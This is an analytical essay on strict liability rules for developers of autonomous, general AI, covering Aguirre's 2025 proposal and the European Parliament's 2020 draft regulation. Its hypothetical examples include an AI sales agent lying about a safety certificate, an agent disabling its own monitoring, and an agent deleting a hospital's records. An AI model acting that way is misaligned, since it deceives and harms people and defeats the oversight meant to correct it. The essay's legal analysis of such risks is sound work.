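# Strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general AI: the main designs and how they work

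## Fault, strict liability and the choices a liability rule must make

Strict liability for AI developers is a proposed rule that would make a company that trains an AI system pay for the harm the system causes, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Its advocates mainly want to apply it to systems that are highly capable, autonomous (they act for long stretches without a person approving each step) and general (they handle many kinds of task). Scholars and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have drafted versions of the rule.

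The rule belongs to tort law, which decides when someone who suffers harm can recover money from whoever caused it. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Introduction to Tort Law* lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as the purposes of tort law. Deterrence matters most in arguments about AI, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

The proposals repeatedly refer to three kinds of party: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it into a service; and the user, who gives it tasks. One company can be all three. Many proposals cover only frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, which bills usually define by how much computing power or money went into training them.

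### The basic terms

Under negligence law, people have to pay for harm only if their failure to take reasonable care caused it. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay, but a careful driver who hits one because a tyre burst without warning does not.

Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. If a pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner pays however strong the cage was, though the neighbour must still prove that the tiger caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses the tiger example in *Your AI Breaks It?*, along with one about rubble from a dynamite blast.

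Product liability sits between these rules. The claimant has to prove that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Someone scalded when the handle comes off a new kettle must show that the handle was defective, but not that the factory's quality checks were inadequate.

Often several people cause one loss. Suppose two builders each make a mistake and their wall falls on a parked car. Under joint and several liability, the car's owner can collect the whole repair bill from either builder. The builder who paid can then recover the other's share through a claim for contribution.

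The repair bill in that case is compensatory damages, money that covers the claimant's own loss. A court might add punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, if one builder had seen the wall leaning and plastered over the crack.

Last, a regulatory compliance defence protects a defendant who met specified regulatory duties. The protection can be complete, or it can fail if the claimant proves worse conduct. Under such a defence, a restaurant that kept its chicken at the legal temperature would owe nothing to a customer who fell ill anyway.

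### What each rule makes a developer pay

Suppose a developer is about to deploy an AI agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $10 million. By spending $3 million on precautions such as testing and monitoring, the developer can cut the probability to 4% and the expected harm to $4 million. The spending is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $6 million, twice what it costs. A court that weighs costs against risks would therefore find the developer negligent for not taking these precautions.

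| The developer's choice | Its expected cost under negligence | Its expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending on care | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $3 million on care | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |

The developer spends the $3 million under either rule. Under negligence it compares $3 million with $10 million, and under strict liability it compares $7 million with $10 million. Both rules produce the right amount of care if courts set the standard of care correctly, a result that the economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits to work by Brown in 1973.

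The rules differ in who bears the remaining $4 million. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so the people whom the agent harms bear that loss. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives the two rules create. His argument depends on distinguishing how carefully someone does something from their "level of activity", meaning how much of it they do.

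Suppose the developer is considering four deployments of the agent, each with the costs just given. Before those costs, the first would earn it $12 million, the second $8 million, the third $5 million and the fourth $2 million. Under strict liability each deployment costs the developer $7 million, so it goes ahead with only the first two. Under negligence each costs it $3 million, so it goes ahead with the third as well. The third deployment earns the developer a net $2 million but imposes $4 million of expected harm on strangers, which leaves society $2 million worse off even though nobody has been careless.

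In the notation of Shavell's survey, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *z* the number of times the injurer engages in the activity, and *b(z)* the benefit from doing so. The best level of care, *x\**, minimises *x + p(x)h*. The best level of activity is the point where the benefit of one more round equals its full cost:

*b′(z) = x\* + p(x\*)h*

An injurer under strict liability faces this same condition. Under negligence, the last term disappears because an injurer who takes due care pays no damages, and the condition becomes *b′(z) = x\**. In the example, *x\** is $3 million and the missing term is $4 million. That term is larger for activities that remain more dangerous after everyone has taken care, so the choice between the rules matters more for them.

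Strict liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that might keep an old crane under a fault rule because it knows that an injured person would struggle to prove the clear need for a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm has a reason to replace the crane anyway. For an AI developer, a comparable precaution might be for engineers to read reassuring test results sceptically, which a court is unlikely to write into a standard of care. Strict liability is also simpler for the court to apply, because the court has to measure the harm but need not work out the ideal level of care and compare the defendant's conduct with it.

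These results assume that the developer can pay the damages and that its earnings reflect the good its system does, which may not hold for AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the second assumption and concludes that negligence is the better foundation for AI liability. The simple version of the model also leaves out the victim's behaviour. Where victims can also reduce the risk, strict liability normally comes with a defence of contributory negligence, which defeats a careless victim's claim. Even then, no rule based on care alone gives both sides the right level of activity, and Shavell concludes that the choice of rule depends on whose activity it matters more to control. That seems to favour strict liability when an AI agent harms someone who never dealt with it, and less clearly when it harms the user who started it.

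### How US law treats AI harm by default

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers in the United States as of mid-2026. It covers physical injury and property damage well, but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Product liability might apply too, but no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability is mainly reserved for abnormally dangerous activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that US courts often rely on, defines these as activities that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second. A single company's gas network may also fail it if the pipes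 run throughout a community, which suggests that a very widely used AI service could too. Shavell thinks the second condition is a mistake and says it appears to be unique to the United States. Legislatures can ignore it and impose strict liability by statute, which is one reason so many of the AI proposals are bills.

### Why autonomy makes fault hard to prove

A negligence claim normally starts from something a person did, such as a driver reading a text message or a surgeon leaving a swab inside a patient. But an AI sales agent might invent a fire-safety certificate to close a deal, and the buyer's warehouse might burn down as a result, without anyone at the seller or the developer having chosen the lie. If a human salesman had told it, his employer would have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's wrong. That rule requires a wrongdoer, however, and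 the law does not recognise software as a person who can commit a wrong. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, think that courts could plausibly extend the rule to AI agents.

Without that extension, the buyer has to find an earlier careless decision about training, testing or release, and show that a careful one would have prevented this particular lie. Weil expects such claims to fail often. In his example, a developer does all the standard safety training and testing, but someone gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The court would ask whether the company took the usual precautions, but probably not whether it was reasonable to release the model at all. Similarly, a court in a road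 accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk.

Ramakrishnan disputes the analogy. Courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason they could not say the same about releasing a dangerous model. If he is right, negligence law can cover the worst deployment decisions. A jury would still need rough estimates of the deployment's value and its remaining risk, the figures an outsider is least likely to have.

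A 2025 California statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not help plaintiffs obtain the missing evidence of carelessness.

The number of parties involved makes the search harder. Weil and colleagues expect a handful of developers to supply general-purpose models to many intermediary firms, which will run agents built on those models. Any of these parties, or the user, may have caused a failure. The system may not have been good enough for the job, it may have pursued a goal that nobody gave it, or a user may have told it to do harm. In the last case the user is liable but may have no money, and a terrorist group is unlikely to be deterred by a damages award. Ramakrishnan describes a university that takes a copy of a developer's model and trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks that if the university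 does this carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed, the university should pay and the developer normally should not. That seems fair, but the patient would begin the lawsuit without knowing which of them made the mistake.

The patient also cannot simply inspect the model for an explanation. Developers themselves understand the capabilities and goals of advanced systems poorly, so even a developer that opened all its files might be unable to explain why its agent acted as it did. Developers also keep most of these files closed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to check safety claims or establish liability after an accident.

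The first lawsuits suggest that claimants can at least find something specific to allege. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release its chatbot before a rival's. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan infers from cases of this sort that when a model behaves outrageously, evidence of negligence will usually turn up. But he thinks that finding it costs money, which lowers the settlement a claimant can expect and may deter some people from suing. His evidence comes from chatbots that talked to the person who was harmed. If an agent damages a stranger's computers, the stranger may have much less evidence, so strict liability would help more by removing the need to prove fault. The stranger would still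 have to show whose agent it was and that it caused the damage.

### The choices in designing a rule

A liability rule for AI must specify what triggers it. The trigger can be harm alone, harm from a certain kind of system, harm above a certain size, a defect, or conduct that would be a crime or a tort if a person had done it. A narrow trigger excludes ordinary software but creates disputes about what it covers. If strict liability attaches only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by itself presumably qualifies. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should treat a model that only finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code.

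The drafter also has to decide who is liable. The developer usually knows most about the system and has the most money, while the deployer and the user know more about the task at hand. The law can make all of them potentially liable, or it can place all liability on one named party, which is called channelling.

Defences can undo much of what the trigger achieves. Suppose a statute imposes strict liability on the developer with $3 million of worthwhile care and $4 million of remaining harm, but makes compliance with a safety regulation a complete defence. If the regulation requires the same $3 million of care, the developer's expected cost falls from $7 million back to $3 million. The nominally strict regime then works like negligence, with a regulator instead of a court setting the standard of care. A safe harbour, a condition that returns a developer to ordinary fault-based liability,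 has a similar effect, except that the claimant can still try to prove carelessness.

When more than one party is liable, the rule must determine how they share the loss. Suppose an accident costs $10 million, the court finds the developer 20% responsible and the deployer 80%, and the deployer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $10 million from the developer, and the developer's $8 million contribution claim against the deployer is worth nothing. If each party owes only its own share, the victim gets $2 million. Either the victim or the developer has to bear the risk that the deployer cannot pay, and the developer at least had some say in who received its model.

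The last choice is how to handle harm that exceeds what the developer can pay. A company worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether its system does $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so liability for compensation alone gives it no added incentive to prevent damage beyond $1 billion. The drafter can require insurance, set up a public fund, or charge developers more for smaller accidents that nearly became much larger.

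## Aguirre's 2025 proposal: strict liability where autonomy, generality and capability combine

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a liability rule harsh enough that companies would choose not to build the most dangerous AI systems. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but he presents the essay as his own opinion. The institute published its own model bill in 2026.

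Aguirre's essay proposes liability alongside three other measures: public accounting of the computing power used for AI, hard caps on that power, and licensing with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Aguirre presents liability as the quick measure. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so a legislature could raise that liability without first writing detailed technical standards. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force.

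### What triggers strict liability

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can do. Aguirre suggests reading it as "autonomous general intelligence", because he thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In March 2025 he thought that only humans had all three. He wants legislation to declare that creating or operating such a system is an abnormally dangerous activity, and therefore subject to strict liability. Claimants would then not have to argue about whether a popular AI service is "in common use" and so exempt under the usual American test. He cites as precedent the transport of explosives, petrol, poisons and radioactive waste, for which regulation and case law have already established strict liability.

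He gives a test for each property, with examples:

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | it can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone can easily make it able to | self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | it has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
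| Intelligence | it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, does so across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero plays games, and GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI language models from 2023 and 2025. The table lists none of them as strong in all three properties. A self-driving car acts alone but can only drive, so it would stay under existing road regulation and ordinary liability.

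These tests come from Aguirre's appendix on safety standards. His appendix on liability defines the systems exempt from strict liability, which he calls weak, narrow or passive, and its definitions don't quite match the tests. Under the safety appendix, a system is strong in intelligence if it reaches expert level at what it does best. Under the liability appendix, it is weak if it falls below expert level at the tasks its developer intends it for. A travel-booking agent that is mediocre at booking travel but superb at breaking into computers would be strong under the first definition and weak under the second. A legislature would do better to use the first, because the agent could break into people's computers whatever its developer intended.

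### An agent of 2026 under the three tests

A coding agent of 2026 would easily pass the generality test, because GPT-4 already did. Autonomy needs more evidence. Anthropic measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works on each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The longest turns matter more here, because Aguirre's test concerns what a system can do rather than what it usually does. An agent that programs for 45 minutes without help is doing many-step work.

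Some of the larger numbers that people quote about agents measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent ran. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A "time horizon" of five hours therefore means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human expert five hours.

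OpenAI's internal figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, come closer to what a court would want to know. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents could complete, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents often still needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can complete.

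Naam's point would help a developer contest the intelligence test more than the autonomy test. An agent that botches a six-hour task may still have acted alone for much of it, and its mistakes may hurt someone.

A developer would therefore contest intelligence most strongly. Aguirre counted o3 as strong in early 2025, and agents have improved since. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could argue that an expert needs good judgement. The claimant would answer that Aguirre counted o3 as strong without it. Aguirre's examples favour the claimant, so strict liability would probably already apply to the leading agents of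 2026.

The answer changes if the rule covers only what Aguirre calls "full" AGI, which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No 2026 agent with METR's results would qualify. The essay uses both the lower and the higher threshold, so a bill based on it would have to choose one.

### Who pays, and for what

Under Aguirre's rule, anyone who creates, provides or hosts the model is strictly liable, and the liability is joint and several. Suppose one company trains a model, another builds an accounting agent with it, and a third runs the agent on its servers. If the agent deletes a hospital's billing records, the hospital can collect its whole loss from any of the three. Aguirre expects fault to be hard to trace along such a chain, but he doesn't say how the companies should divide the cost. The server company might have to pay for the whole loss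 despite knowing the least about the model. That possibility gives it a reason to choose its customers carefully, but may also seem unfair.

The strict liability rule doesn't cover end users. Presumably a user who tells an agent to attack someone remains liable under ordinary law, though Aguirre doesn't discuss this. It may be hard to tell users from providers. For example, a bank looks like a user when it uses an agent for its own bookkeeping, but like a provider when it offers the same agent to its customers.

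The rule covers "any harms" that the model or its actions cause. Read literally, that includes the purely financial and emotional harm that negligence law mostly leaves out. Aguirre sets no upper limit on damages but doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so victims could still go unpaid if a disaster bankrupted everyone liable.

### Personal liability and orders to stop

Aguirre doubts that lawsuits against companies are enough, because they take years and he expects the payments to be too small to matter to a large AI developer. So he wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

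The threat of prison for executives partly addresses the problem that a company can't lose more than it is worth, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on how much money the company has. But no executive could be prosecuted after a disaster so large that no courts survived it.

Executives' liability, unlike the company's, also depends on fault. A prosecutor would have to show what a director knew and ignored, which again raises the problem of finding evidence inside the company. If a chief executive approved a release after engineers warned her in writing that the agent could disable its own monitoring, she might well be guilty of gross negligence. If the engineers had instead misread the tests and told her the agent was safe, the company would still be liable for the harm, but she probably would not be.

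All of these penalties come after the harm. Aguirre also wants legislation to allow injunctions, court orders that would stop a company from training or running an AI system that is clearly in the danger zone and arguably poses a risk to the public. An injunction could prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. But the essay doesn't say who could ask for one, or how much proof a judge would need. Someone living beside a quarry is the obvious person to object to blasting there, but it is less obvious who should bring a case against a training run that might put everybody at some small risk. The judge would also have to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do, which its own developers may not know.

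### How a developer claims a safe harbour

A developer can return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive system has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification.

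Claiming that a system is small takes the least work, because the developer only has to supply credible estimates of computing power. Aguirre's proposed caps start at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. To qualify for the safe harbour as small, a model would have to be at least ten times below both caps, with at most 10^26 operations in training and 10^19 per second when running.

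His accounting rules make that threshold harder to avoid. A developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) has to count the training of both. If the small model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the larger one took 8 × 10^25, each is below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above it, so the developer can't claim that the small model falls below the threshold. The same rule applies to Ramakrishnan's university, which retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. It must add its own computing to everything the developer used, so to avoid strict liability it would probably have to rely on the model being narrow or passive.

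Aguirre accepts that computing power is a poor guide to danger. He cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that took 10^27 operations to train could be matched three years later with about 6 × 10^25. The new system would be just as capable but would count as small, unless the regulator had lowered the threshold.

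The other four grounds require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, supported by evidence. The developer prepares it, and a government agency or an auditor accredited by the agency must approve it. For the guarantee of safety, the developer can offer a mathematical proof or a risk analysis that finds a negligible level of expected harm. Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a numerical probability of something happening and a reason to believe it, as in other fields where failures kill people. But he says that today's general AI systems are unpredictable in practice and even in principle, and that formal proofs currently work only for quite short programs. Few developers of general agents could honestly claim this ground soon.

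The safe harbours are meant to change what companies build. Suppose a developer can release either an autonomous agent or a version that needs a person's approval at every step and that users can't easily modify. The second version earns less but also does less harm.

| | Autonomous agent | Approval version |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before these costs | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| Spending on care | $3 million | $3 million |
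| Expected harm that remains | $4 million | $1 million |
| Developer's profit if negligence applies to both | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer's profit under Aguirre's rule | −$1 million | $1.5 million |
| Net benefit to society | −$1 million | $0.5 million |

Under negligence, the developer releases the autonomous agent because it doesn't pay for the $4 million of remaining harm. Under Aguirre's rule, the autonomous agent would lose money, so the developer releases the approval version, which is also better for society. Victims of the approval version still bear its remaining $1 million of harm unless they can prove carelessness. Even so, the safe harbour seems worthwhile if the approval version really is much safer.

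Aguirre expects these arrangements to change as regulation arrives. Complying with the regulations would then become the safe harbour, and systems that lack one of the three properties would get lighter rules. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need approval of a safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer would need a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays within authorised limits, and the system would need features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. A developer that met these conditions would face only fault-based liability, even though strict liability was meant to discourage this type of system.

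That is a large concession to developers. Victims lose little if the regulator's limits are tight, because little harm remains, but if the limits are loose or out of date, victims lose their strict liability claims when regulation has also failed to protect them. State bills that make compliance a defence have the same problem and lack Aguirre's licensing system.

### Can a court measure the three properties?

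Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role towards its user, and the user's role towards the agent. Most evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, so a court that used them to assess autonomy might instead measure intelligence a second time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, and an "autonomy certificate" could state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A court could easily read such a certificate, but the certificate describes what the agent is permitted to do, while Aguirre's test includes what someone could easily make it do.

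Putting a scale like this into law has a precedent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation, which underpin both regulation and industry practice. But those levels cover only driving, while a general agent's autonomy may vary by task. The same agent might need constant help with a tax return and none with a cyberattack.

Intelligence is easier to test, but the measurements are rough enough that opposing experts could dispute them before a jury for weeks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out its publicly available tasks cut the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Errors in the estimated task times might mean that the leading models' horizons were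 about 30% too high, but METR couldn't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. The problem was growing by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the same capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Rough numbers matter less because Aguirre puts the burden of proof on the developer. He would treat an uncontrollable AGI as abnormally dangerous unless the developer has a safety case, so the developer of a very large model can't escape strict liability just by pointing out that the tests are inconclusive. Makers of ordinary software can show early on that strict liability doesn't apply to them by estimating their computing power. The hardest cases would involve a developer that never claimed a safe harbour and says after an accident that its system was always weak or passive. Aguirre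 leaves how courts should handle these cases to future standards.

### When a user turns a passive model into an agent

A user can write a program, often called a harness or wrapper, that carries out a language model's suggestions and reports back the results. This lets a model that only answers questions, and so seems passive, take actions. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper uses a harness to connect a chatbot to a client's email and bank account, and the chatbot pays $200,000 to a fraudster who sent a convincing invoice. The case raises the question of whether the developer supplied a passive model.

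Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer's liability depends on how much the bookkeeper had to change. A model isn't passive if it can act after modest modification, so the developer would remain strictly liable if the program took an afternoon to write. The bookkeeper might also be liable as the provider of an agent, or might count as an end user and fall outside the strict rule. This approach stops a developer from selling an agent with one part missing and blaming the customer who adds it. It also makes the developer liable for harm from connections that it didn't make and may not know about.

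Another approach is to assess the system as deployed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out how organisations can decide how much autonomy to allow an AI application, based on the model, its harness and the surrounding procedures. This would suit a dispute between the developer and the bookkeeper over who should bear the loss, because the bookkeeper chose to give the chatbot access to the bank account. But most harnesses don't exist before a model's release, so the approach wouldn't suit a pre-release decision about a safe harbour.

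Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He lists GPT-4 among systems without strong autonomy, and says that general AI of that period mostly worked as an assistant largely because it wasn't competent enough to handle complex actions. A more competent model can do far more with the same wrapper, so fewer general models will qualify as passive as they improve. Aguirre suggests that developers could keep them passive by deliberately training models to plan poorly, or by building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the product less useful. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also couldn't rely on removable safeguards, because Aguirre would have regulators assume that someone will remove them.

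### Who decides what is safe enough

Aguirre wants groups of companies to develop the standards with government agencies and non-governmental organisations. The standards would define the terms in the rule, the contents of a safety case and the conditions for approving one. It makes sense to involve the companies because they know the most about how their systems fail, but they would also be helping to decide how easily they can escape strict liability. Aguirre complains that AI companies claim to support reasonable regulation and then oppose nearly every proposal. They seem unlikely to be less self-interested when writing standards for safety cases.

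The standards would have to define, among other things, a "negligible" level of expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $10 million, the same as a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. A standard based only on expected harm would treat a system posing the first risk the same as one posing the second. A regulator might reasonably be stricter with the first system, because no company could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

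Approval would also depend on what auditors get to see. Kierans and colleagues found secrecy at many AI laboratories and, to remedy it, propose a comprehensive system of safety documentation that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. A similar system would make Aguirre's safety cases more credible and give victims evidence if the approval turned out to be wrong. They may need it, because Aguirre doesn't say whether a mistaken approval still protects the developer. If it does, victims must prove negligence against a company that can show the court an official finding that its system was safe.

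Aguirre writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" from a new technology, and that AI will need powerful regulators like those for aviation and medicines. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly called liability a useful tool but didn't think it resolved his largest concerns. In Aguirre's plan, strict liability mainly serves to make dangerous systems unprofitable until regulators are ready. That could deter a company that expects to be sued and wants to survive, but one that expects to reach AGI before any case comes to trial may take the risk. For such a company, Aguirre relies on injunctions and the caps on computing power.

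## The European Parliament's 2020 draft regulation and what replaced it

Aguirre wants liability to stop companies from building certain AI systems. The European Parliament drafted a much milder strict liability rule for autonomous AI in October 2020, assuming that the advantages of AI would far outweigh its disadvantages. Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to a car owner, who is allowed to create a risk for other people but has to insure against it.

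The European Parliament can't formally propose EU laws, so its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution that asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a regulation, with a full draft attached. Members passed it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state has to write a directive into its own law. The Commission never proposed the regulation, but proposed two directives instead and withdrew one of them in 2025.

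### Which systems the draft covered

The draft applied strict liability only to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if, when operating autonomously, it had a significant potential to harm people in a way that was random and went beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. The more autonomous the system's decisions, the more significant that potential may be. Its significance also depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm and on the manner and context of use.

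The draft defines "autonomous" broadly. A system qualifies if it interprets input and uses preset instructions without being limited to them, even if it pursues a goal someone gave it. Most modern AI agents would probably qualify, so the requirement of randomness excludes more systems. That requirement concerns whether the potential victims can be identified in advance. A delivery robot crossing a public square might hit any passer-by, whereas a hospital knows which patient a surgical robot might injure, and that patient has normally consented. An agent that can break into computers anywhere on the internet seems closer to the delivery robot.

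For strict liability to apply, a system had to meet the definition and also appear on a list in an annex, along with the critical sectors where people use it. The Parliament left the list blank for the Commission to fill in. The Commission would review it at least every six months, and each change would take effect six months after adoption. Companies could therefore look up whether strict liability applied to them, but a new kind of agent might harm people before strict liability covered it. The resolution suggests an exception for unlisted systems that the Commission hasn't yet assessed and that repeatedly cause serious harm, but the draft's articles don't include it.

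A list organised by sector doesn't work well for general-purpose agents. A self-driving car fits easily on such a list, but an agent that both books travel and edits a power company's software is harder to place. Aguirre treats generality as part of the danger and would exempt the car as narrow, whereas generality plays no part in the Parliament's definition.

Unlisted systems fell under fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof. The operator had to pay unless it could prove that it wasn't at fault, usually by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every update.

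### Who counted as an operator

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run the gas heating in its apartment blocks, and the agent's developer hosts the model and keeps updating it. The property company is the "frontend operator", because it benefits from the system and has some control over the risk. The developer is the "backend operator", because it continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. A developer that publishes its model's weights and provides no further service probably isn't an operator.

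A user is strictly liable only if the user also counts as an operator. The distinction is unclear because "control" includes any action that influences how the system operates, which, read literally, might include a tenant setting the thermostat.

Operators are jointly and severally liable, and they share the loss according to how much control each had over the risk. If a court attributes 60% of the control to the developer, and the property company pays the victims €3 million, the property company can recover €1.8 million from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the property company bears that €1.8 million too. No operator can claim a contribution from the others until the victims have received everything the draft entitles them to.

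However, the draft has a large exception for developers. It excludes backend operators whose liability already fell under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which requires claimants to prove a defect. A company that both makes an AI system and is its only operator would be strictly liable. But the developer that supplies the property company might face only product liability, depending on whether software counts as a product. The Parliament asked the Commission to settle that question and to treat developers as producers. If the Commission had agreed to both requests, many developers that supply other firms would have escaped strict liability. The draft is therefore mainly a rule for whoever runs an AI system, who often isn't its developer.

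### What the operator had to pay

An operator of a listed system can't escape liability by proving that it was careful or obeyed safety regulations, or by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as an earthquake. The draft doesn't define the term, so an operator might argue that it includes a sophisticated cyberattack. If the victim contributed to the accident, the operator pays less. Operators can't use contracts to take away the victim's rights.

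The draft requires both frontend and backend operators to carry insurance adequate for the compensation they might owe. It caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. If one operation of a system harms several people and their combined claims exceed the cap, each person's payment is reduced in proportion.

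Suppose the heating agent is on the list and causes a gas explosion that injures three neighbours and damages two buildings. Applying the two caps separately gives these payments:

| Victim | Loss | Payment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | €3 million | €1 million |
| Second neighbour | €2 million | €0.67 million |
| Third neighbour | €1 million | €0.33 million |
| Owner of the first building | €3 million | €0.75 million |
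| Owner of the second building | €1 million | €0.25 million |
| Total | €10 million | €3 million |

The victims are left with €7 million of uncompensated losses. They might not be able to recover this through an ordinary negligence claim, because the draft preserves several other kinds of claim, including contract and product liability, but doesn't mention negligence. The Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for disasters in which the damage far exceeds the caps, though it opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

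The Parliament justified the low ceiling by saying that it covers harm to one person from one operation of a system, while a defective product line can injure many people. But the rule for reducing payments applies the same ceiling to all the victims together. The draft also doesn't define "operation", so if an agent damages a thousand companies' computers in one night, the total cap might be €1 million or €1 billion, depending on whether a court counts one operation or a thousand.

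Low caps also weaken deterrence. The developer in the earlier example could spend €3 million to cut the probability of a €100 million accident from 10% to 4%. If all the damage is to property and one cap applies, the most it could owe under the draft is €1 million. The spending would then reduce its expected payments from €100,000 to €40,000, and a saving of €60,000 is too small to justify it. Uncapped negligence liability would deter this developer better if victims could prove fault. The caps do make insurance cheaper, which mattered to the Parliament because it feared that high premiums would hold back research. Nuclear law also combines strict liability with caps and insurance, but the sums are far larger.

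### Why the Commission chose fault instead

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as designed to work with member states' fault-based rules. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. Victims would still have had to base their claims on fault. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review.

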